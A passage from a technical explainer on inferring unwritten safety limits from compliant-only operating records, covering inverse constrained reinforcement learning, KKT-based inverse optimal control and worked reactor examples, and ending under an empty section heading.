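# Inferring unwritten safety limits from operating records that contain only compliant conduct

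## Operating records, written limits and unwritten ones

Inverse-constraint inference is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate the limits skilled people respect by studying what those people did. The methods take an operating record, meaning the logged states and actions of an aircraft, plant or vehicle in ordinary service, and produce a set of situations or actions that an automated controller should treat as off limits. Researchers call the approach inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) when it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical score. Aviation and the process industries look well suited to these methods because they log a great deal, accidents are rare, and the experts in the record (pilots, controllers, plant operators) seem to keep to some limits that no manual contains.

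### What aircraft and plants record

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, a crash-protected unit that keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight data for accident investigators. It logs dozens of parameters, including altitude, airspeed, heading, control positions and engine thrust. It samples vertical acceleration several times a second because a hard landing lasts only a moment. For routine analysis, airlines use data from a quick access recorder, which records much the same data, often with more parameters, and stores it on a removable card or sends it to the airline after landing.

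The plant equivalent is the historian, a database of time-stamped sensor readings, valve positions, controller settings and alarms. A large plant may log many thousands of signals. To save space, many historians store a new value only when it differs from the last one by more than a set amount, so a flat line in the archive can hide small movements.

Airlines use flight data monitoring software to search their records for trouble. The software compares each flight with preset thresholds, such as a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute close to the ground or a certain vertical acceleration at touchdown. When a flight exceeds a threshold, the software flags an exceedance, usually with a severity grade, and safety staff investigate it or add it to a trend. An exceedance is therefore a departure from a limit or target that the airline already had in mind, and often it is nothing worse than an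 untidy approach. The software flags nothing for a limit that nobody has entered, even if crews always observe it.

### Four boundaries that all go by the name of limit

The word "limit" can refer to several boundaries, some closer to disaster than others. The coolant pressure in a pressurised-water reactor has several such limits, and so does an airliner's load factor, which is the lift on its wings as a multiple of its weight and which pilots measure in g.

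The outermost limit is the point at which something breaks. Nobody knows the exact pressure at which a particular reactor's coolant system would rupture, but engineers know a pressure it has survived. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2004), a set of template rules for one common reactor design, lists a design pressure of 2,500 psia (pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum) for the coolant system. Every component must pass a water-pressure test at 125% of that figure before any fuel is loaded. Similarly, the structure of a large airliner, including its wings, must bear a load of typically 3.75 g, one and a half times the highest its designers expect in service, for three seconds without failing.

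The written safety limit leaves a margin below the breaking point. For American reactors, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, defines safety limits as bounds on process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. The coolant pressure limit comes from engineering codes that allow a brief peak of 110% of design pressure in the vessel and 120% in the piping. The NRC uses the stricter of the two, which gives 2,735 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). A licensee whose reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down, notify the NRC, review the cause and wait for permission to restart. The airliner's written limit is typically 2.5 g with the flaps retracted.

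Some safety limits concern conditions that operators cannot measure directly. Reactor fuel must not melt at the centre of its pellets, where there is no thermometer, and its metal cladding must not lose contact with liquid water, because an insulating film of steam would let the cladding overheat, oxidise and weaken. Operators therefore work from a chart of permitted combinations of power, coolant temperature and pressure. The chart is based on a calculation that the hottest rod has at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, of never forming that film. Such a limit is a surface in several variables, so a threshold on any one of them would not capture it.

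Section 50.36 requires automatic protection to be set so that it corrects an abnormal situation before the plant reaches the safety limit. According to NRC training material, relief valves open when coolant pressure climbs, to keep it from reaching the settings that trip the reactor or open the safety valves. The trip settings also allow for instrument error. For the low-pressure signal that starts emergency water injection, the fifth revision of the NRC's template gives sample values of 1,850 psig as the nominal setting and 1,839 psig as the lowest acceptable value. The counterpart on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners is envelope protection. In normal operation with the flaps retracted, the flight computers hold the load factor to 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls. This protection acts at the written limit, whereas a reactor trip must act before the plant reaches its limit.

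Crews usually work in a narrower range than the limits allow. The pressure control system of such a reactor holds coolant pressure in a narrow band around a setpoint, normally 2,235 psig in the NRC training material, which is 500 psi below the safety limit. Airline pilots seldom bank more than about 30 degrees, and a level turn at that angle puts about 1.15 g on the wings. Both practices are largely written down too, in a control setting and in airline procedures, but crews also have unwritten habits. The operators of one unit might know that a spray valve responds slowly and so change power more gently than the procedure allows, or the pilots of an old aircraft might extend the flaps well below the permitted speed. The archive would contain the gentle power changes and the low speeds but no reason for either, and the pilots may only be trying to reduce wear on the flaps.

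Plants keep to this inner range for safety, not merely out of habit, because a safety limit caps the peak of a disturbance and normal operation has to leave room below it. Accident calculations start from assumed initial conditions, and section 50.36 turns those assumptions into separate rules, the limiting conditions for operation. A reactor running at 2,700 psig would be inside its pressure safety limit but would have almost no room for the next surge.

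All these layers affect the record. A data historian may hold years of readings with almost none between the control band and the safety limit, and the control system, the relief valves, the written rules or the operators' own caution could be the reason.

### Why some limits stay unwritten

Written limits come from analysis. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, explains that if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, the specification will impose the same limit. A danger that nobody analysed cannot enter the specification this way. Section 50.36 also requires a limiting condition for any structure, system or component that operating experience has shown to matter to public safety, but someone must first notice that experience and argue for the limit.

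*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason. Constraints are hard to state mathematically when they change over time, depend on context, or come from the expert's own experience. Its example is a car merging onto a motorway. A small gap that is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic is dangerous in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. Drivers adjust to these conditions without a formula, and it is not obvious how to write one.

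Limits that depend on context can still be written down. The NRC template lowers the permitted temperature at the centre of the fuel by 58°F for every 10,000 units of burnup, a measure of the energy the fuel has already produced. It also allows an hour to correct excess coolant pressure in a reactor at power but only five minutes in one that has shut down, because the steel of a colder vessel may be less ductile. Engineers could write these rules because they had a model of how the danger varies. Limits are likely to remain unwritten when nobody has such a model, as with the slow spray valve on one unit.

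According to the NRC manual, revisions to technical specifications are expensive and slow to approve, so many utilities keep former specification items in a separate manual that they can change more easily. A limit can therefore be missing from the licence but written down elsewhere at the plant. For that reason, "implicit limit" here means a boundary that experts respect but that is not in the rules or model available to the learner, the program doing the inference. Asking the plant for its other manuals may be the easiest way to find some of these limits.

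The question becomes practical when an automated controller runs the plant. A controller that is given only the written limits and set to maximise throughput will treat everything inside those limits as available. If running close to a boundary increases throughput, it will run there for hours. Trips would still catch many of the consequences, but they protect against the disturbances that designers foresaw, and a plant that trips often runs poorly. Human crews avoid much of the region that the written limits allow, so there is little experience of what happens there. To keep the controller within the region that experience covers, a designer has to find out what limits the crews observe.

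### States, actions, rewards and constraints

Inferring the limits requires describing the task as a series of decisions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a reactor's power, temperature and pressure. An action is what the operator does in that state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The reward is the numerical goal that the expert is assumed to pursue, such as high output or a short flight.

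A constraint rules something out regardless of the reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines it as a set of state-action pairs that the task description allows but the real system forbids or cannot produce. The set can rule out a state regardless of the action, an action regardless of the state, or every pair that has some measurable feature. Imposing a constraint on the model means removing the forbidden actions from those available in each state.

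Their illustration is a generic model of a car, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². This is a nominal model, meaning the learner's model of the task before it has inferred any constraint. A particular car on a particular road may never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. One constraint is legal and the other mechanical, but in both cases the higher values are simply missing from the data. The formalism has no separate category for "dangerous", so treating an inferred constraint as a safety limit requires a further assumption about why the expert kept to it.

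Constraints can also be softer than this. Many methods attach a cost c to each state and action and solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

where r is the reward, s and a are the state and action at time t, E is an average over possible runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. (The full version in Liu and colleagues' survey adds a term for randomness in the policy.) If ε is zero and costs cannot be negative, no run may incur any cost, and the constraint is hard. If ε is larger, some runs may go over so long as the average stays below it. Plants have a loose analogue. In one worked example in the NRC template, a plant may run for seven days with a pump out of service before it has to start shutting down, whereas no comparable allowance exists for operating above the pressure safety limit.

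### A penalty is not a constraint

An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to recover the reward itself from conduct. If an expert avoids something, the learner infers that the expert dislikes it and assigns it a penalty. This often reproduces the expert's behaviour well, but problems arise when conditions change, as Liu and colleagues show with a small routing problem.

Two routes lead to a goal. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10, and the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route, giving up 1 point each time. The state may be forbidden, or entering it may carry a penalty of more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, the shorter route is worth only 8.5, so the learner takes the longer one, exactly as the expert does.

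The two explanations lead to different behavior in a new setting where the longer route earns only 8. With the penalty, the shorter route is the better choice at 8.5, so the controller drives through the state that the expert never entered. With the constraint, the controller still takes the longer route, and would do so even if that route earned only 2.

A larger penalty would have prevented this, but the demonstrations show only that the penalty exceeds 1, not how large it should be. This makes a constraint attractive for safety work, where Scobee and Sastry argue that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard rule than as a penalty. Liu and colleagues note, however, that folding the constraint into a single corrected reward makes training more stable, though what is learned is harder to transfer to new settings.

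None of this proves that the expert was obeying a constraint. The expert may have been weighing the drawbacks of each route and would have taken the shorter one if the detour had been worse. In that case, the penalty describes the expert more accurately, and the constraint forbids something the expert would have done. The demonstrations fit both explanations, so choosing between them depends on what one believes about the task.

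### A record without forbidden examples

A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam and messages that they have marked as genuine. Operating records have thousands of examples of what people did, but none marked as forbidden. For written limits there is at least a paper trail, since American power-reactor licensees must file an event report when they exceed a safety limit. Nobody files a report when a crew leaves its customary range, and if the range is unwritten, there may be nobody who could say that the crew had left it. The analyst therefore usually starts with a compliant-only record, which is one that the analyst takes to contain no breach of the limit in question.

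Conduct may be missing from an operating record because it was unsafe, pointless or against company policy, or because the occasion for it never arose. Inverse-constraint inference narrows these explanations by using the reward, which it usually takes as known. If conduct would have gained the expert nothing, the reward already explains its absence. The method infers that conduct was forbidden when it would have increased the expert's reward but the expert never chose it. The likelihood calculation is fairly simple, but reading its result as a safety limit requires assuming that the experts avoided the conduct because it was dangerous, and that the record, despite any gaps, covers enough of what they were free to do.

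## How a limit is reconstructed from compliant records

Suppose a reactor runs each shift at 300, 310, 320, 330 or 340 °C. Running hotter produces more, so these settings earn rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The written limits allow all five, but over 20 recorded shifts the crews used only 310 and 320. An analyst wants to know which of the three unused settings the crews were treating as off limits.

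The records contain no use of 300, 330 or 340. Crews had an ordinary reason to skip 300, since it earns the least, but skipping 330 and 340 reduced their output on every shift, which the reward cannot explain. A rule that forbade everything absent would be too crude, because it would treat all three alike. Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into a calculation that identifies conduct as forbidden when it was expected but is absent. The reactor is invented and far simpler than a real one, but the same calculation applies to larger tasks.

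### What experts would do without the limit

To decide which absences are surprising, the analyst needs a forecast of what experts would do if the written limits were the only ones. Scobee and Sastry take theirs from the maximum entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. It assumes that experts favour rewarding conduct but do not always choose the best option. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

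P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and β measures how closely the expert pursues it. The expert is a perfect optimiser when β is very large and chooses at random when β is zero. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the model allows, which makes the probabilities total 1. Scobee and Sastry assume that the scale of the reward already reflects β, so they drop β from the formulas.

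In the reactor, a trajectory is a single choice of temperature. Each extra unit of reward makes a setting about 2.72 times as likely, and the sum is

Z = 1 + 2.718 + 7.389 + 20.086 + 54.598 = 85.79

If there is no hidden limit, the model therefore predicts 340 on 64% of shifts, 330 on 23%, 320 on 9%, 310 on 3% and 300 on 1%. The chance of 20 shifts with none at 340 would then be less than two in a billion. Either the model of the crews is wrong or something kept them away from 340.

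### Why the best constraint removes the most probability

Now add a constraint C, which makes some trajectories unavailable. If the N demonstrations are independent of one another, the probability of the whole record D is

P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × Π exp(R(ξ)) 1_C(ξ)

The product runs over the demonstrations. The indicator 1_C(ξ) is 1 if a trajectory satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise, and Z(C) sums over only the trajectories that the constraint allows. Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that is most probable given the record. If the analyst considers all candidates equally probable beforehand, this is, by Bayes' rule, the constraint under which the record is most probable.

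The analyst takes the demonstrations and their rewards as given, so the choice of C can change the formula in only two places. A constraint that forbids anything in the record turns one of the indicators to 0, and the probability of the whole record becomes 0 with it. A constraint that leaves the record alone affects only Z(C), and a smaller Z(C) makes the record more probable. The amount by which Z shrinks is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that C removes, and dividing this by Z gives the probability that the original model assigned to them. The best constraint is therefore

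C* = the C that maximises P(trajectories removed by C), provided that C removes no demonstration

Forbidding 340 °C reduces Z from 85.79 to 31.19, which makes each recorded shift 2.75 times as probable and the record of 20 shifts about 600 million times as probable. Forbidding only 300 °C would reduce Z to 84.79 and make the record 26% more probable.

The underlying idea is slightly older. In 2018, Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay generated trajectories that earned more reward than the demonstrations and inferred that a constraint must lie somewhere along them. Scobee and Sastry point out that this shows where a constraint could be, but not which of the possible constraints is most likely. The probability calculation ranks the possible constraints by likelihood.

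Because C must not remove any demonstration, a single bad run can keep the method from finding a limit. If one crew in the 20 shifts had run at 330, the method could not forbid 330, even if the other 19 crews were deliberately avoiding it. Scobee and Sastry say that all demonstrations must respect a constraint perfectly for the method to learn it. An analyst would therefore have to remove any breaches first, which is difficult when the limit that defines a breach is still unknown.

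### Adding constraints one at a time

If any combination of constraints is allowed, the calculation produces the crude rule of banning everything absent from the records, because each additional ban on something absent reduces Z a little. Scobee and Sastry considered limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large combinations. Penalising size would mean comparing every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra state, action or feature.

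They chose a greedy search instead. Its candidates are small constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature, and it adds them one by one:

1. Start with the nominal model and no inferred constraints.
2. For each candidate that touches no demonstration, calculate how much probability it would remove from the current model.
3. Take the candidate that removes the most, and measure how much it would improve the model's fit to the record.
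4. If the improvement is above a threshold, keep the constraint and return to step 2 with the updated model. Otherwise, discard it and stop.

The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the record and the model:

D = Σ P_D(ξ) log[P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ)]

P_D(ξ) is the share of the record that follows trajectory ξ, and P_C(ξ) is the probability of that trajectory under the constrained model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The rewards and the record stay the same from one step to the next, so when the new divergence is subtracted from the old one, the only term left is the improvement, log(Z before / Z after), using natural logarithms. The search for the reactor goes as follows.

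| Step | Setting considered | Expected share of shifts before the ban | Z after the ban | Gain in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 °C | 63.6% | 31.19 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 330 °C | 64.4% | 11.11 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 300 °C | 9.0% | 10.11 | 0.094 |

Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 for their own examples. With that threshold, the search marks 340 and 330 as forbidden and stops before it reaches the harmless 300 setting. The crude rule would have banned all three. How the crews divided their 20 shifts between 310 and 320 does not matter, because the split cancels out of the gains.

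The 300 setting narrowly escapes a ban. A gain of 0.1 corresponds to an expected share of 9.5%, and by the third step the expected share for 300 is 9.0% of shifts, up from 1.2% at the start. Each ban spreads the lost probability over the remaining settings, so the absence of a setting that was rarely expected at first becomes more noticeable.

The result also depends on the scale of the reward. If the crews cared half as much about output, the five settings would earn 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the gain from banning 300 would be 0.21, and the search would ban it. If they cared twice as much as first assumed, the gain would be only 0.016. The record is identical in each case. The inference therefore requires knowing how strongly the reward drives the crews, which no data historian records.

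Scobee and Sastry offer a partial remedy when something has changed. The analyst learns the reward from conduct recorded before the change, then looks for constraints that explain how conduct differs afterwards. A plant could do this after replacing a pump, for example. The method would not work for a habit the crews have had since the plant opened, because there is no earlier record to learn from.

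The threshold tests how much a ban improves the description of a typical shift, not how confident anyone should be that the ban is real. Scobee and Sastry base it on KL divergence because the probability of a record depends on how many demonstrations it contains, even when they are all alike. The gain from banning 300 is therefore 0.094 whether the record has 20 shifts or 200, although the longer record is much stronger evidence for the ban. If crews were free to use 300 and did so 9% of the time, the chance of not seeing it would be 15% in 20 shifts and less than one in 100 million in 200.

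The search would miss a limit at 300 °C even if every operator knew that running that cool caused some problem, because the low reward would still explain why no shifts ran at that temperature. The method can find only a binding limit, meaning one that changes what the expert does because the expert would otherwise gain by crossing it.

### Longer tasks and uncertain outcomes

A real demonstration has many steps, so there are usually too many possible trajectories to list. Scobee and Sastry adapt an algorithm from Ziebart and colleagues to avoid this. A backward pass starts at the end of the task and computes how the modelled expert would act in each state. A forward pass then starts at the beginning and tracks the share of trajectories that have included each state, action or feature at least once. Repeat visits don't count, because a single visit to a forbidden state is enough to rule out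 a trajectory.

When a task takes several steps, a ban can also rule out earlier actions. If a constraint leaves no permitted action in some state, any action that is certain to lead to that state must also be banned. This may leave other states with no permitted action, so the procedure repeats until it bans nothing new. In a plant, a ban on high pressure could extend to states in which pressure is still acceptable but is rising too fast for any action to stop it in time.

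A greedy search may not find the best set of constraints, but its shortfall is bounded. After i rounds, the constraints found so far remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best possible set of i constraints would remove. That is 75% after two rounds, about 70% after three, and never less than about 63%. This guarantee covers only how much probability the constraints remove. Even the set that removes the most may differ from the limits that the experts were observing.

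The formula for P(ξ) is exact only when actions have predictable results, and it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, one action might have a 1% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earn nothing, while another always earns 3. If the model weights each outcome by its probability and by exp(reward), the lucky outcome dominates because exp(10) is about 22,000. The model then predicts that a sensible operator would gamble 92% of the time. Operators who decline the gamble, which earns only 0.1 on average, would appear to be obeying a hidden limit.

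David McPherson, Kaylene Stocking and Shankar Sastry corrected this in 2021 by using causal entropy, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. Their version models each action using only what the expert knows at the time, and it averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over permitted actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

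Here s′ is the next state, Q is the value of an action including what follows it, and π is the resulting policy. In the gambling example, this predicts that the operator gambles 5% of the time. The rest of the reasoning is the same, with V in place of log Z. Forbidding an action lowers V, which makes the remaining actions more probable. An operator facing random events cannot always be sure of avoiding a forbidden state, so McPherson and his co-authors permit an action if its chance of leading to each forbidden state stays within a set level.

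### Training a network to recognise forbidden conduct

Temperatures vary continuously, and the state of an aircraft combines dozens of measurements, so a program cannot test every state. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of forbidden states and actions with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and returns a feasibility value ζ between 0 and 1, which is near 1 if the action is permitted in that state and near 0 if it is forbidden. The feasibility of a trajectory is the product of the values at its steps, so one clearly forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory.

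This product takes the place of the indicator in the likelihood. Writing θ for the network's adjustable weights, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

L(θ) = average over demonstrations of [βR(ξ) + log ζ_θ(ξ)] − log ∫ exp(βR(ξ)) ζ_θ(ξ) dξ

The integral is the continuous counterpart of Z(C). Training adjusts the weights in whichever direction increases L, and that direction is the gradient

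∇L(θ) = average over demonstrations of ∇log ζ_θ(ξ) − average over the policy's trajectories of ∇log ζ_θ(ξ)

The policy pursues the reward under the network's current constraints. The first term raises feasibility where the experts went, and the second lowers it where the policy went. If both go somewhere equally often, the two terms cancel. If only the policy goes there, only the second term remains, and the network learns to forbid that conduct.

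In the reactor example, this method behaves much like the greedy search. Suppose each of the five settings has its own feasibility value, all five values start equal, and the crews split their shifts evenly between 310 and 320. The gradient with respect to the logarithm of each setting's value is the setting's share of the record minus its share of the policy's choices: −0.64 for 340, −0.23 for 330, −0.01 for 300, +0.41 for 320 and +0.47 for 310. As in the greedy search, the setting pushed down most is 340, which the policy chose most often and the crews never used. The gradient for 300 is small but also negative, and there is no stopping rule to cancel it. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for low feasibility values to push the network toward forbidding as little as possible.

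Every change to the network changes the policy that the second term needs, so training alternates between updating the network and updating the policy. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these steps constraint update and forward control. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small grid in which an agent looks for the shortest path to a goal. The first round has no constraints, so the policy heads straight for the goal. The experts took a different path, so the algorithm forbids a region on the direct one. In the second round, the policy finds a new path that still differs from the experts', and the algorithm forbids part of that path too. The rounds continue until the policy reproduces the experts' path.

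The forward half is a constrained reinforcement learning problem. Anwar and colleagues train a second network, the policy, to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, while keeping the average of 1 − ζ(ξ) below a small budget α. The budget cannot be zero because the feasibility network never returns exactly 1, so no policy would meet it. A multiplier λ sets the penalty for exceeding the budget, rising while the policy is over it and falling while the policy is under. The randomness bonus matters because the gradient assumes that the policy follows the maximum entropy distribution. Without the bonus, the policy would tend to settle on the single most rewarding trajectory.

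Training a new policy after every small constraint update would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues use one batch of trajectories for several updates. To correct for the batch being out of date, they weight each step by its new feasibility value divided by its old one. These weights become unreliable as the constraints move away from those that produced the batch, so the algorithm also estimates how far the old and new policies have diverged and trains a new policy once the gap is too large.

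Liu and colleagues describe a weakness in the constraint half: the update tends to treat whatever the policy visits as infeasible and whatever the experts visit as feasible, but the two often overlap. In a plant, almost every trajectory would pass through the same start-up sequence. Such shared states receive conflicting updates, which slow training and can lead the network to classify safe states as forbidden. A 2024 method by Peng and Billard tries to avoid this by first identifying data that is reliably infeasible, then training the classifier on that data and the demonstrations.

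Anwar and colleagues do not need equations for how the system behaves, but they do need somewhere to run the policy. In early rounds, the policy will often enter states the experts avoided, because that is how the algorithm identifies what they were avoiding. Nobody would allow this on the real plant, so the method needs a simulator that is accurate in conditions the plant has never experienced.

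### Inferring a limit from the slope of the reward

Inverse optimal control, a related approach from control engineering, avoids trial runs by examining the demonstrations more closely. An expert who stops at a limit while the reward is still rising leaves a trace, because a small step further would have earned more. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions make this precise. They describe what must be true at the best solution of a problem with limits, under some technical assumptions. Write the expert's task as

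maximise Σ r(xₜ, uₜ) subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0

In this notation x is the state, u is the action, f describes how the system responds, and c is positive wherever conduct is forbidden. The conditions use a combined function called the Lagrangian:

L = −Σ r(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ νₜ·(xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)) + Σ λₜ c(xₜ, uₜ)

The multipliers ν and λ act as prices. The price λₜ is the extra reward that the expert could gain at time t for each unit by which the limit moved outwards. There are four conditions:

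- **Stationarity**, ∇L = 0: once the prices are included, no small change to the states and actions would help.
- **Primal feasibility**, c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0: the expert respects the limit.
- **Dual feasibility**, λₜ ≥ 0: relaxing the limit can never cost the expert anything.
- **Complementary slackness**, λₜ c(xₜ, uₜ) = 0: if the expert is not right at the limit, its price is zero.

An engineer who knows the limit can use these conditions to find the best states and actions. Inverse methods instead take the states and actions from the record and solve for the limit and its Lagrange multipliers.

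In the reactor example, suppose the temperature can vary continuously up to an unknown limit T*, and the reward rises by 0.1 for each degree. On a shift at 320 °C, one more degree would have earned another 0.1, so stationarity requires λ to equal 0.1. Because λ is above zero, complementary slackness implies that T* is exactly 320 °C, so one shift is enough to identify the limit. If the reward had peaked at 320 °C, λ would be zero, and the limit could be 320 °C or anything higher.

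The reward was also rising on the shifts at 310, so the same argument puts T* at 310, but the crews who ran at 320 exceeded that limit. No single limit satisfies the conditions on every shift. The maximum entropy model avoids this problem because it allows for experts sometimes choosing less than the best. KKT methods find the limit that comes closest to satisfying the conditions, and the remaining error is called the residual. With T* at 320, the shifts at 320 fit perfectly, and each shift at 310 has a stationarity error of 0.1.

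*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) assumes a linear system, a quadratic cost and limits that are straight boundaries, such as a cap on a weighted sum of temperature and pressure. It first considers an ideal case in which the analyst knows how many limits there are and when each one was binding. The limits can then be found by solving linear equations. With two measured variables, for example, two different points where the expert was at the boundary are enough to draw it.

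Analysts rarely know either of these things, so Papadimitriou and Li minimise the residual over the limits and their Lagrange multipliers together. This is hard to solve jointly because the unknown limits and multipliers are multiplied together, but holding either fixed leaves a simple least-squares fit. Their algorithm alternates between the two until the solution stops changing, though that solution may not be the best overall. When the number of limits is unknown, they add one at a time and keep it if it reduces the residual by more than a chosen threshold, much as Scobee and Sastry do with KL divergence.

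This approach needs little data because it gets so much information from each demonstration. However, it traditionally requires equations for how the system behaves and a formula for the shape of the limit. It is also sensitive to errors in the reward, because stationarity depends on the reward's slope, and a model can predict the reward closely at every recorded point and still have the wrong slope.

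### Counterfactual KKT

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents Counterfactual KKT, a method intended to work without either the equations or the trial runs. In 2018, Chou looked for constraints along trajectories that earned more reward than the demonstrations. The new method applies that idea inside a learned model, so nobody has to execute those trajectories.

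The method first trains a network on the expert data to predict the next state from the current state and action. A second network represents the limit and returns a number that should be positive for forbidden conduct. This network is trained using two sources of information, the first of which is the KKT conditions, applied to the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues apply them to each recorded step separately, because the full version, which links every step to its neighbours, was numerically unstable. They also add a term that discourages the network from placing all the expert's conduct far inside the limit, since such a limit would not explain why the expert held back.

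The KKT conditions say little about places the experts never went. For this, the method generates counterfactuals, meaning alternative versions of what the expert did:

1. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's actions to produce 64 alternative sequences.
3. Run each sequence through the learned model from the same starting state, and run the expert's own actions through it for comparison.
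4. Add up the reward over the stretch, plus an estimate of what the final state is worth for the rest of the task.
5. If an alternative scores higher than the expert's own actions, label it infeasible and train the limit network to return positive values along it.

The estimate in step 4 guards against short-sighted alternatives. An operator can often produce more for a few minutes but do worse over the next few hours, and such an alternative is unattractive rather than forbidden. Step 3 runs the expert's own actions through the model, so both scores come from the same imperfect simulator. The noise can be large. In the simulated robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so well over half of the altered actions end up at −1 or 1.

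The justification for step 5 is the paper's Lemma 1. Let J be the discounted reward over a stretch of H steps plus the value of the best permitted continuation:

J = Σ γʰ r(xₕ, uₕ) + γᴴ V*(x_H)

The sum runs from h = 0 to H − 1, and V* is minus infinity if no permitted continuation exists. The lemma is that if the expert's trajectory is globally optimal, any alternative from the same state with a higher J than the expert's own actions must break the constraint in at least one of its H steps.

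Suppose the alternative broke no constraint. If it had no permitted continuation, J would be minus infinity and could not be higher than the expert's. If it had one, the alternative followed by its best continuation would be a permitted trajectory that had a higher reward than the expert's. This is impossible because the expert's trajectory was already the best permitted one.

The conclusion depends on assumptions that Zhang and colleagues do not expect to hold exactly in practice. The lemma requires the true dynamics, but the method uses a model trained only on the experts' own transitions to predict the results of actions the experts did not take. V* can't be computed directly, because it is the best value attainable within the limit that the method is trying to find. The method instead estimates V* from the returns the experts earned and has to extrapolate to states they may never have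 reached. Finally, the lemma guarantees only one forbidden step somewhere in the stretch, while the training raises the average over all 24 steps, so it can classify some safe steps as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues defend these approximations with tests in simulated tasks where they knew the true limits.

The assumption about the expert is the most demanding. The KKT conditions require only that no small change would have improved on what the expert did. The lemma requires that no permitted alternative, however different, would have scored higher under the analyst's reward. Pilots who always fly a good route when a slightly faster one is equally safe would satisfy the first requirement but not the second. If the method generated the faster route, it would label that route infeasible.

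Some of the reactor crews fail even the weaker test. On a shift at 310 °C, running at 320 would have earned more, so the method would label 320 infeasible. Other crews in this record ran at 320, and the KKT part of the training treats their conduct as permitted, which would partly counteract the mistake. If every crew had kept to 310 out of habit, nothing in the record would contradict the label, and the method would report the habit as a limit.

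## Why the inference tends to forbid too much

A record of only compliant conduct is consistent with any ban on something nobody did. The likelihood calculation even treats the record as some evidence for every such ban, so without a threshold or a penalty, the method would forbid everything the experts happened not to do, including things they avoided only out of habit. How much that evidence should count depends on factors outside the formula, such as how the record was produced and what the experts were trying to achieve.

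### Every extra ban improves the fit

Suppose an analyst has settled on a constraint C and adds a ban B that touches no demonstration. Only Z(C) changes, and it cannot grow, so

P(D | C and B) / P(D | C) = (Z(C) / Z(C and B))ᴺ ≥ 1

The two sides are equal only when B removes nothing that C still allowed. If the candidates are unrestricted, the best fit therefore bans everything absent from the record, which is why Scobee and Sastry searched the candidates one at a time.

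In the reactor example, the search narrowly rejected the ban on 300 °C. That ban would have made the record of 20 shifts about 6.6 times as probable, and a record of 100 shifts about 12,500 times as probable.

The amount forbidden also depends on how finely the analyst divides the temperature scale. If the archive holds readings to the nearest degree, there are 41 possible values from 300 to 340, and 20 shifts can cover at most 20 of them. To the nearest tenth of a degree, there are 401 values, so the best-fitting unrestricted constraint would forbid at least 95% of them, including values directly between two that the crews used. Nobody who knows about reactors would believe that one is safe at 314.2 and 314.4 but not at 314.3, but the likelihood formula doesn't include that knowledge.

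Neural networks smooth over such gaps but still have the underlying problem, as *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains. The bonus for randomness gives the learner's policy some chance of visiting every reachable state, so training pushes the network towards forbidding any that the experts never visited, dangerous or not.

An over-restrictive constraint can go unnoticed for a long time. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough training, a policy that obeys the inferred constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert did. This holds for the task in the record, which the controller can perform without entering the region that the constraint wrongly forbids. A new task might require that region. For example, a plant that has always run at full power might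 have to follow the daily swings in electricity demand, and the constraint might rule out the efficient way to do so because it passes through states that were safe but unused.

### Were the experts choosing from everything permitted?

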